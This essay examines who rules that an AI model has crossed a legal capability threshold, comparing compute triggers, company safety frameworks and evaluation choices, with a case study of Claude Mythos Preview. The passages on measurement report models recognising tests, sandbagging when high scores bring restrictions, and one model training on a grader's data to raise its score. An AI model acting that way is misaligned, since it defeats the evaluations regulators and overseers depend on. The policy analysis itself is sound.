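# Who decides that an AI model has crossed a legal capability threshold

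## What is a capability trigger, and what has to be decided?

Most laws on artificial intelligence regulate particular uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or recognizing faces. A smaller and newer group regulates the model itself because of what it can do. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government and several US states have singled out the most capable general-purpose models, which one company trains and thousands of others build on. Lawmakers worry that such a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could break into computer networks with little human help, and they want its developer to take precautions before that happens. A capability trigger is the point at which the developer's extra duties begin. It may be a level of ability or a proxy that is easier to measure.

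Triggers of this sort are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that puts whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity under more scrutiny. The Federal Reserve gives closer attention to US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and European regulators do the same for online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU. Who does the measuring matters little for a bank's assets, which appear in its accounts, but it matters a good deal for an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack, which has no comparable record.

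### Writing the rule and applying it

A capability trigger affects a developer only after somebody has written it and somebody has ruled that a particular model has reached it. These jobs are easy to confuse because a single body sometimes does both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define how much risk society should accept. Even if that is right, a regulator may not have the staff to test a model. A developer might also apply a threshold honestly when the threshold itself is badly written.

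A determination is a ruling that a model has or has not crossed a trigger. It is called a designation when a public authority makes it in a formal decision addressed to a company or model. Debate about AI law has mostly concerned how high the threshold should be and how demanding the duties should be. Determinations have had less attention, even from the companies that make them. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed the kinds of threshold in company policies and listed "how to make determinations about when thresholds are crossed" among the open questions.

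### The triggers now in use

The most common trigger is training compute, the total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26.

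Those two figures are the ones in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the moment. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

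California's SB 53, which the legislature passed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

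New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single model and more than $100 million in aggregate, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 replaced those spending thresholds with California's two numerical thresholds. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

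The revenue test is somewhat suspect because it doesn't measure anything about a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had cautioned against ordinary company-size thresholds, citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek as proof that a small organization can build a very influential model. California's legislators seem to have known this, since they concede in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

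Other triggers describe the ability itself. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, covered models that could, for instance, substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could readily test for that, so the order's reporting duties applied provisionally to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that an early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered any model above 10^26 operations and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. This performance clause would have extended the law to more models as training became more efficient. After complaints from industry, legislators replaced it with a minimum training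 cost of $100 million, which would have narrowed the law as computing became cheaper.

A trigger can also be secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Read strictly, that phrase refers to setting the threshold. A later clause refers to the federal government determining whether a model meets it, though the drafters may not have distinguished between the two decisions.

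Finally, companies write their own triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when they appear. SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require such frameworks. The compute count and the revenue test determine which companies the statutes cover, and each company's own thresholds then determine when it must add safeguards. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones, from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

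| Trigger | Who writes it | Who rules on a model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU legislature; the Commission can amend the figure | The developer notifies; the Commission can designate | Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | The developer | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if "large" |
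| New York RAISE Act | State legislature | The developer, though a state office can pursue large developers that fail to file | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, in secret | The NSA Director | Voluntary early access for the government, for up to 30 days |
| Company safety framework | The company | The company | Whatever safeguards the company has promised |

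### Why laws count operations

Lawmakers count the operations used to train a model because models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable, and because operations are easy to count. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. It explains that people can determine with high certainty whether a training run exceeded a given number of operations, but not whether a model performs at a high level on tasks that threaten national security. Good tests of general-purpose models are notoriously hard to build, and testers can run them only once a model exists.

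A developer plans its compute in advance, so it can know before training starts that it will fall under the law. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets, and that a developer has little to gain from cutting compute to stay under the threshold, because it will generally get a weaker model. The threshold also excludes small firms, which can't afford training runs of that size.

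Still, compute is easy to establish only in comparison with capability. There was no standard way to measure it when Heim and Koessler wrote, and they disagreed with the EU about what to include. They would count only the main training run. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and both state laws count later training by the developer. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one robotics model), but by the estimates they cite, improvements made after the main run can be worth five to twenty times the original compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily disclose the exact figure, or even track it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says compute can be harder to verify than capability, because an outsider may be able to rerun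 a capability test, but confirming a compute total requires the ability to monitor the machines.

The more serious objection is that training compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of capability. Pistillo and Villalobos defend compute thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), but they identify four ways to get a highly capable model while staying below one. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model it already has, or use more computation when the model answers questions rather than during training. The last method needs no additional training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative rather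 than measured, but a hundredfold reduction would take a model from California's threshold to well below Europe's.

More models also cross a fixed threshold every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above an estimated 10^25 FLOP, far more than the handful of leaders the EU had in mind. No model had passed 10^26 FLOP when the Biden order adopted that figure. xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for the 10^26 line. It made some sense at the time because the largest models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or fewer, so any model above the line would have used more compute than any before it. US export controls on supercomputers had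 the same problem in the 1990s, when ordinary commercial machines kept passing the legal definition and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly.

Defenders and critics of compute thresholds want fairly similar things. Heim and Koessler, the best-known defenders, would use the thresholds only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Ansari, a critic, would keep them as a pre-screen. The evidence supports that use but not much more. A filter is useful only if someone then examines the models it catches, and perhaps some that it misses. That examination requires the judgment about capability that lawmakers avoided by using an operation count.

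Triggers that track danger better leave more to the judgment of the person applying them, and this is also true of the proposed repairs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would define frontier AI as any model that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition would not become outdated the way the 10^26 threshold has, but somebody would have to choose the benchmarks, run them and rank the results. It could also miss a narrow model with one dangerous skill, as the paper acknowledges.

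### Who might decide, and how to compare them

Four kinds of decision-maker are plausible. The developer can rule on its own model, as happens under SB 53. A government body can do it, whether a regulator such as the European Commission or a security agency such as the NSA. An accredited outside auditor could do it under a public license. So could a panel of experts who work for neither the company nor the state. The EU already has a Scientific Panel, but it can only warn the Commission about a model, through a "qualified alert", and cannot make the ruling itself.

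Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold and far under the American ones, and the model turns out to be exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. In California, the developer would correctly calculate that the law does not apply, and no state official could rule otherwise. The European Commission could still designate the model, because the AI Act allows it to consider benchmark results, the number of users and other criteria regardless of compute. The NSA Director could find that the model passes the classified hacking test, but only if the developer chose to submit it. An auditor instructed to verify the operation count would check only that, while an expert panel free to choose its own questions might start with the model's hacking ability.

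Part of that spread comes from differences between the rules, but people can also disagree about whether a model meets the threshold in a single rule. Suppose a rule imposes extra duties once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help, and a model's test results are mixed. A developer planning to launch in two weeks has a reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold, while an official who would be blamed for an attack has a reason to conclude that the model has crossed it. They could disagree in this way even if both were honest.

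The candidates can be compared on access to information, conflicts of interest, speed and fairness to the developer. The decider needs access to the model, the training records and the people who know how to bring out the model's full ability. On conflicts of interest, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that when companies alone judge whether a rule covers them, hardly any may conclude that it does, as happened with an earlier AI policy in New York. Speed matters because a ruling that arrives months after release may protect nobody. Fairness depends on whether the company can know the standard in advance, see the evidence against it, respond and appeal, all of which are harder when the benchmark is classified.

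SB 53 includes a partial version of such a list. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, favoring ones that people can apply early, simply, and without relying on the developer's word. Those criteria suit an operation count, but they offer little help with the remaining test, which is how a decider handles uncertainty when competent people have examined the same model and the results conflict.

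## Why can two competent assessors disagree about the same model?

A written threshold rarely specifies which tests to run or what score counts as crossing it. Assessors have to decide these things themselves, and they can decide differently in good faith. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organizations. Its system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, records many of the choices behind Anthropic's verdicts.

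### From a threshold to a verdict

An assessor first turns the threshold into a threat scenario that specifies who would misuse the model, for what purpose and with what other help. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic concedes that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview already does this, as do many other models, because they make such people more productive in general. The company chose a narrower reading, under which the model must help about as much as constant access to a world-leading expert would. By that standard, Mythos Preview has not crossed the threshold. Two assessors who read the threshold differently could therefore disagree about the model before either had run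 a test.

Many thresholds rest on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk the company will accept.

Next the assessor chooses tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common approaches. An assessor can compare the new model with an older one that was judged safe, test for a particular skill that experts consider the bottleneck to an attack, or simulate much of the attack with some people using the model and others working without it. Comparing models takes few resources but gives only indirect evidence of harm. A bottleneck test misleads if the experts picked the wrong bottleneck, since a model that is poor at thinking up new weapons may still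 help in a way nobody tested. Simulation is the most realistic, but it takes too many resources to repeat for every model.

Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos Preview gave mixed results. Ten PhD-level biologists each had up to 16 hours with the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and outside graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to work. In a separate test of designing RNA sequences, the model's average score beat at least three quarters of 57 human specialists. Anthropic treats sequence design as an early indicator that is not conclusive on its own. An assessor who gave that test more weight would have been more worried than Anthropic was.

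A test measures only the ability that the assessor brings out, so elicitation can change the verdict too. Much depends on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. The company treats a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, below both marks, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one, above both.

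The assessor also has to decide how to score a refusal. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested its GPT-6 Astra model, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. Counting them as failures would have produced a lower estimate of the model's ability from the same transcripts.

The result then needs a baseline. Anthropic measured how much its model adds to what people could do with the tools of 2023. An assessor who compared it with the other models on sale in 2026 would probably find that it adds less. Whether the standard is relative or absolute also matters. For its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons, Anthropic asked biologists to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus and counted the critical errors, any of which would have ruined the work. People using Mythos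 Preview made an average of 4.3 errors out of a possible 18, against 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but it missed the company's mark for a notable result, which was fewer than 1.8. The groups had only 12 and 10 members. A group using the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, better than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because it had four days for the task instead of three.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the results meet the threshold as worded. Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that speed up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. The company's index of benchmark scores showed that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 before Mythos Preview, depending on where it placed the start of the change. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed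 the acceleration to human research, and the officer in charge of its framework judged from the model's daily use that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. The company was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model, and it admitted that the basis is hard to show to anyone else. A competent reviewer who had seen only the index might well have leaned towards the opposite conclusion.

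### Where the measurements go wrong

A model's score depends heavily on how much work it may do on each task. Evaluators set this limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often reports hacking ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the leading models at roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a law had set its threshold at a full working day of expert hacking, those models would have crossed it only with the higher limit.

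*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually reach higher scores with a large inference budget. A fixed, modest budget can therefore understate each generation by more than the last. It isn't clear how large a budget an assessor should use. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in simulated attacks. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the operator needed no special skill. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. The type of task may explain some of the difference, since AISI found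 that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as in coding, and that every model levelled off early on a set of medical questions. The right budget also depends on how much an attacker would spend, which the assessor has to guess.

For the same reason, a verdict can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because someone may later give it more tokens or better tools. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that assessors leave a margin for this or treat their results as valid for a limited time. A verdict can also go out of date because the developer keeps training the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed a simulated attack on an industrial plant. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber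 capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

Tests can also become too easy for strong models, a problem evaluators call saturation. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, on all ten tries. AISI's suite contained only six tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, with few human timings to support the estimates, and the model solved all six every time. A saturated test can show that a model has passed a certain point, but not by how much. It also cannot show that a model falls short of a threshold, which is what a developer hoping to avoid extra duties wants to show. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks for that purpose, but Mythos Preview beat the thresholds based on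 top human performance on all of them. That left the company with trend lines and the impressions of its staff.

Better tests could fix saturation, but they may not help with models that recognize a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC (the area under the ROC curve), where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors. A model that recognizes a test might behave unusually well, or it might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

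This doesn't show that models routinely hide abilities in ordinary tests. Li and colleagues measured whether a model can spot a test when asked, and a model that can may never wonder about it unprompted. Some evidence suggests that models do wonder. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview in the company's main behavioral tests, counting cases where the model considered the possibility without saying so. Those tests concerned conduct rather than ability, but an assessor who sees a low score on a dangerous skill now has to ask whether the model did its best. Cheating can also raise a score. In one forecasting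 task, Mythos Preview found the grader's data and trained its forecasting program on them, and Anthropic threw out the affected runs.

Even an accurate score measures only how the model performed in the test. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Trials in biology often give participants a clear goal and a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find. Omissions like these make a model look more dangerous than it is, while small budgets and sandbagging make it look safer. No one has measured these errors well enough to say which is larger.

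### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program in which selected companies would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described the model as a leap in finding vulnerabilities and in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Its safety framework did not require it to hold the model back, so strictly speaking nobody was ruling on a threshold. But anyone applying a capability trigger would have to judge this kind of claim.

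The evidence that Mythos Preview could write exploits was strong. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crashes on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher, whereas Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, which is level five. According to the system card, the Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defenses, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs, although Mythos Preview stayed ahead when Anthropic removed them.

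To show that the model could find vulnerabilities, Carlini and colleagues used previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized from its training data. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't responsibly describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will later let it prove which documents it held at the time. Until it releases those documents, outsiders have to take most of the claim on trust.

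Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and treated the two skills separately. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch explained that some skeptics had seen no real difference between the two models because some comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5, and because many benchmarks were nearly saturated.

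Epoch was less sure about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to be useful. It looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organizations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the model's release, but also with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. Epoch concluded that the model was a large advance in writing exploits. Its main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

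Epoch's agreement on exploits is not quite independent confirmation, because several of the scores in its index came from Anthropic. The company also ran its own models on at least one of the new benchmarks, ExploitBench, though the academics who built it verified the results. The scoring rule also affects how large the gap between models looks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 by the intended route and Opus 4.6 on 15, a ratio of about ten to one. If any route counts, the totals are 226 and 36, or about six to one. Either way, the gap is too large for the scoring rule to explain.

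The remaining dispute comes partly from the word "leap", which compares a model with its predecessors. If a law imposed duties when a model made a leap in hacking ability, the verdict on Mythos Preview might depend on whether a leap in one of the two skills was enough. Anthropic and Epoch would probably have agreed on whether the model met an absolute threshold, such as writing a working exploit for a known browser flaw without human help.

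### What only the developer knows

Anthropic and Epoch also worked from different information. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant things that the other cannot check. An AI developer has the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behavior), the training data, versions of the model without safeguards, and records of failed or unpublished tests. Some of these are much more important than others for reaching a verdict.

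The version without safeguards is probably the most important. An outsider who tests only the public model cannot easily tell a refusal from an inability, but a determined attacker may get past the refusals. Training data are useful more narrowly, for checking whether the model has already seen the answers. An assessor can often avoid that problem by using unpublished tests, as Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, did with the RNA sequences it supplied to Anthropic.

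Most tests don't require the weights, because the assessor only has to send the model questions and read the replies. The weights matter when someone suspects sandbagging. Li and colleagues describe earlier research that detected signs of test awareness in models' internal activity and changed the models' behavior by altering that activity. Nobody can do this through an ordinary connection.

Assessors can use records of failed and abandoned tests to judge how far to trust a published score. Anthropic disclosed that a bug had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of context when they could handle a million, and it reran the tests on Opus 4.6. Without that disclosure, outsiders would not have known that the earlier scores might be too low. Some judgments depend on knowing the company's own work. Anthropic's claim that human researchers were behind its faster progress rests on details it considers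 too sensitive to publish, though it shared more of them with external reviewers. Even outsiders with access may not have enough time. Testers who examined an early version of Mythos Preview for research ability worked under such tight limits that Anthropic calls their results a lower bound.

### Disclosing the choices

Sharing records may help two assessors agree if one has seen more than the other, but not if they disagree about what "significant help" means or whether a refusal counts as a success. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on such models, keep a public list of the points in a model's life where the developer has to make value judgments like these. The list would not prescribe the answers, but the developer would record what it decided at each point and on what principle.

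The Commission can already demand documents and test models itself, but Martino Lena argues that this access is not enough while developers define what is relevant. For example, OpenAI disclosed its treatment of refusals in a system card, but nothing there distinguished it from a purely technical step. With a common list of such choices, the AI Office could see that one company counts refusals as successes and another counts them as failures, and ask both to justify their choices.

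The proposal's obvious weakness is that a developer could satisfy it with a sentence of boilerplate at each point, since Martino Lena does not insist that the regulator set a standard for what counts as a good reason. Disclosing a choice also doesn't show what difference it made. It would help if evaluators stated their protocol in full and reported ability across a range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues want, because a reader who thinks the chosen budget was too small could then look up the result at a larger one. Similarly, if developers published the number of refusals, anyone who disagreed with OpenAI's rule could recalculate the score.

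## What happens when the developer decides?

Developers make most of these choices, and in most places they also decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. They were already doing this before any law required it. In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, proposed that AI companies publish which capabilities would oblige them to add safeguards, and the first such policy appeared that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California and New York have since required large developers to have such policies, but they let the companies set the thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed them.

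### Who rules inside the company

Technical staff run the tests and write up the results, and someone senior then decides what they mean. The 2025 versions of the three best-known frameworks assign that decision to different people.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision, and the board of directors can reverse it. The advisory group also approves the threat models behind each threshold, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so it has a say in both where the threshold is set and whether a model has crossed it.

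At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model has stayed below a threshold. Before release, they must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors, but the company's framework does not require their consent. Google DeepMind gives the job to an internal governance body, which must find the company's safety argument adequate before the general release of a model that has reached a threshold.

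None of these procedures gives an outsider a vote. OpenAI's assigns the recommendation and the decision to different people, which helps somewhat because a chief executive who overrules the safety group will probably leave a record of it. The company decides whether outsiders see that record.

Anthropic relied largely on the impressions of a few staff and the responsible officer to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the AI research threshold. Those people probably knew more about the question than anyone else, but they also worked for a company that was preparing a stock market listing. The listing could be worth $2 trillion, according to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026). Nothing suggests that the listing swayed them, but outsiders have no way to check.

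### How much the frameworks promise

At many companies, it is hard to tell who decides. Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, read twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that most did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyzes and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. They published all 780 scores, one for each of the 12 companies on each criterion, along with the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

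The group also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from practices that at least one competitor already follows. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. In analysis and evaluation, the category that includes thresholds, it would score only 39%. No company does this part well, so companies wouldn't gain much by copying one another.

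Some of the governance results bear directly on who decides. Companies in other dangerous industries often have a senior executive who manages risk and can challenge the people selling the product. The median score for having one was zero. Only Anthropic described this role in any detail (75%), while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar (25% each). Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

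The researchers scored what companies had written down, so the scores would underrate a careful company with a thin document and overrate a careless one with a well-drafted document. They acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study, so a company could fairly object that it never agreed to be measured this way. The criteria are also demanding for an industry whose first framework was barely two years old.

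METR's count for the same documents is more favorable. METR found some provision for accountability in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, and a commitment to bring out a model's full ability in seven. Both assessments can be right, because a framework may mention oversight without specifying who can stop a release.

The wording matters most for determinations. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep discretion over big decisions, such as pausing development. An outsider can't predict from such phrases what the company will do. Nor can they tell afterwards whether it kept its promise, which became a legal problem once states began to enforce these documents.

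### When a state enforces a company's own rule

SB 53 makes a developer's own thresholds binding. A large frontier developer must write and publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". It must then comply with the framework, and a violation can cost it up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way, but with higher penalties for repeat violations.

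California therefore has to prove that the company broke its own rule, not that the model is dangerous, and how hard that is depends on the rule. Suppose a framework says that the company will commission an outside review of any model that solves more than half of a named set of hacking problems. If a model solves 60% and the company releases it without a review, the violation is clear. Now suppose the framework says that the company will apply appropriate safeguards when it believes that a model poses a severe risk. If the company releases the same model and says it did not believe the risk was severe, the state's lawyers have very little evidence of a violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of SB 53 is still legally unclear.

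Companies have a reason to keep their commitments vague, because a vague commitment creates almost no legal exposure, while a precise one does. A cautious lawyer reviewing the next version of a framework would presumably push for vaguer wording. The law has some force against a company that skips a test it promised to run, but much less against one that runs the test and interprets the result in its own favor.

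The EU has tried to narrow this gap with its Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office. Measure 4.1 of the Code, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. The word "severe" on its own would not seem to meet that standard. The company still chooses the tiers and decides which one its model has reached, but a regulator can read the criteria it uses.

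Commitment 8 of the Code covers who is responsible for risk within a company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission department responsible for digital policy, explains that a company must assign four responsibilities, which are roughly: supervising (risk oversight), managing the risk (risk ownership), helping and keeping watch (support and monitoring), and checking that the system works (assurance). The company must set out these assignments in its framework. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a culture in which they take a balanced approach to risk.

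A company that did all this would fix much of what Stelling and colleagues criticized, because readers of its framework could find out who was responsible for what. The report focuses on the division of responsibilities because it identifies this as the area most in need of clarification, and it includes a checklist for companies. But Commitment 8 organizes self-assessment and doesn't replace it, so a company could fill all four roles with capable people, give them everything they asked for, and still set its thresholds too high.

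### The same model under different companies' rules

Each company writes its own thresholds, and they are hard to compare. Most of the 2025 frameworks that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects cover biological weapons, but their thresholds describe different events.

| Company and level | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
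| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High | Experts, or people of medium skill | Develop and deliver a new threat (experts) or a known one (medium skill) |
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |

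Suppose a model could guide a chemistry graduate through making a known agent but couldn't help with spreading it. The model would probably meet OpenAI's threshold, because the graduate can now create a known threat. It arguably wouldn't meet Anthropic's, because the graduate can't deploy the weapon. Under Google DeepMind's, somebody would first have to estimate how much harm to expect. The three companies could therefore release similar models and honestly report different results.

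Developers also use different baselines to judge what a model adds. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Under its framework, Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, that test could excuse a model if a competitor already offers the same dangerous help. Stelling and colleagues point to a similar problem in several frameworks that measure risk relative to other companies. If each company compares itself with the rest, the whole industry can lower its standards without any single company appearing to do so.

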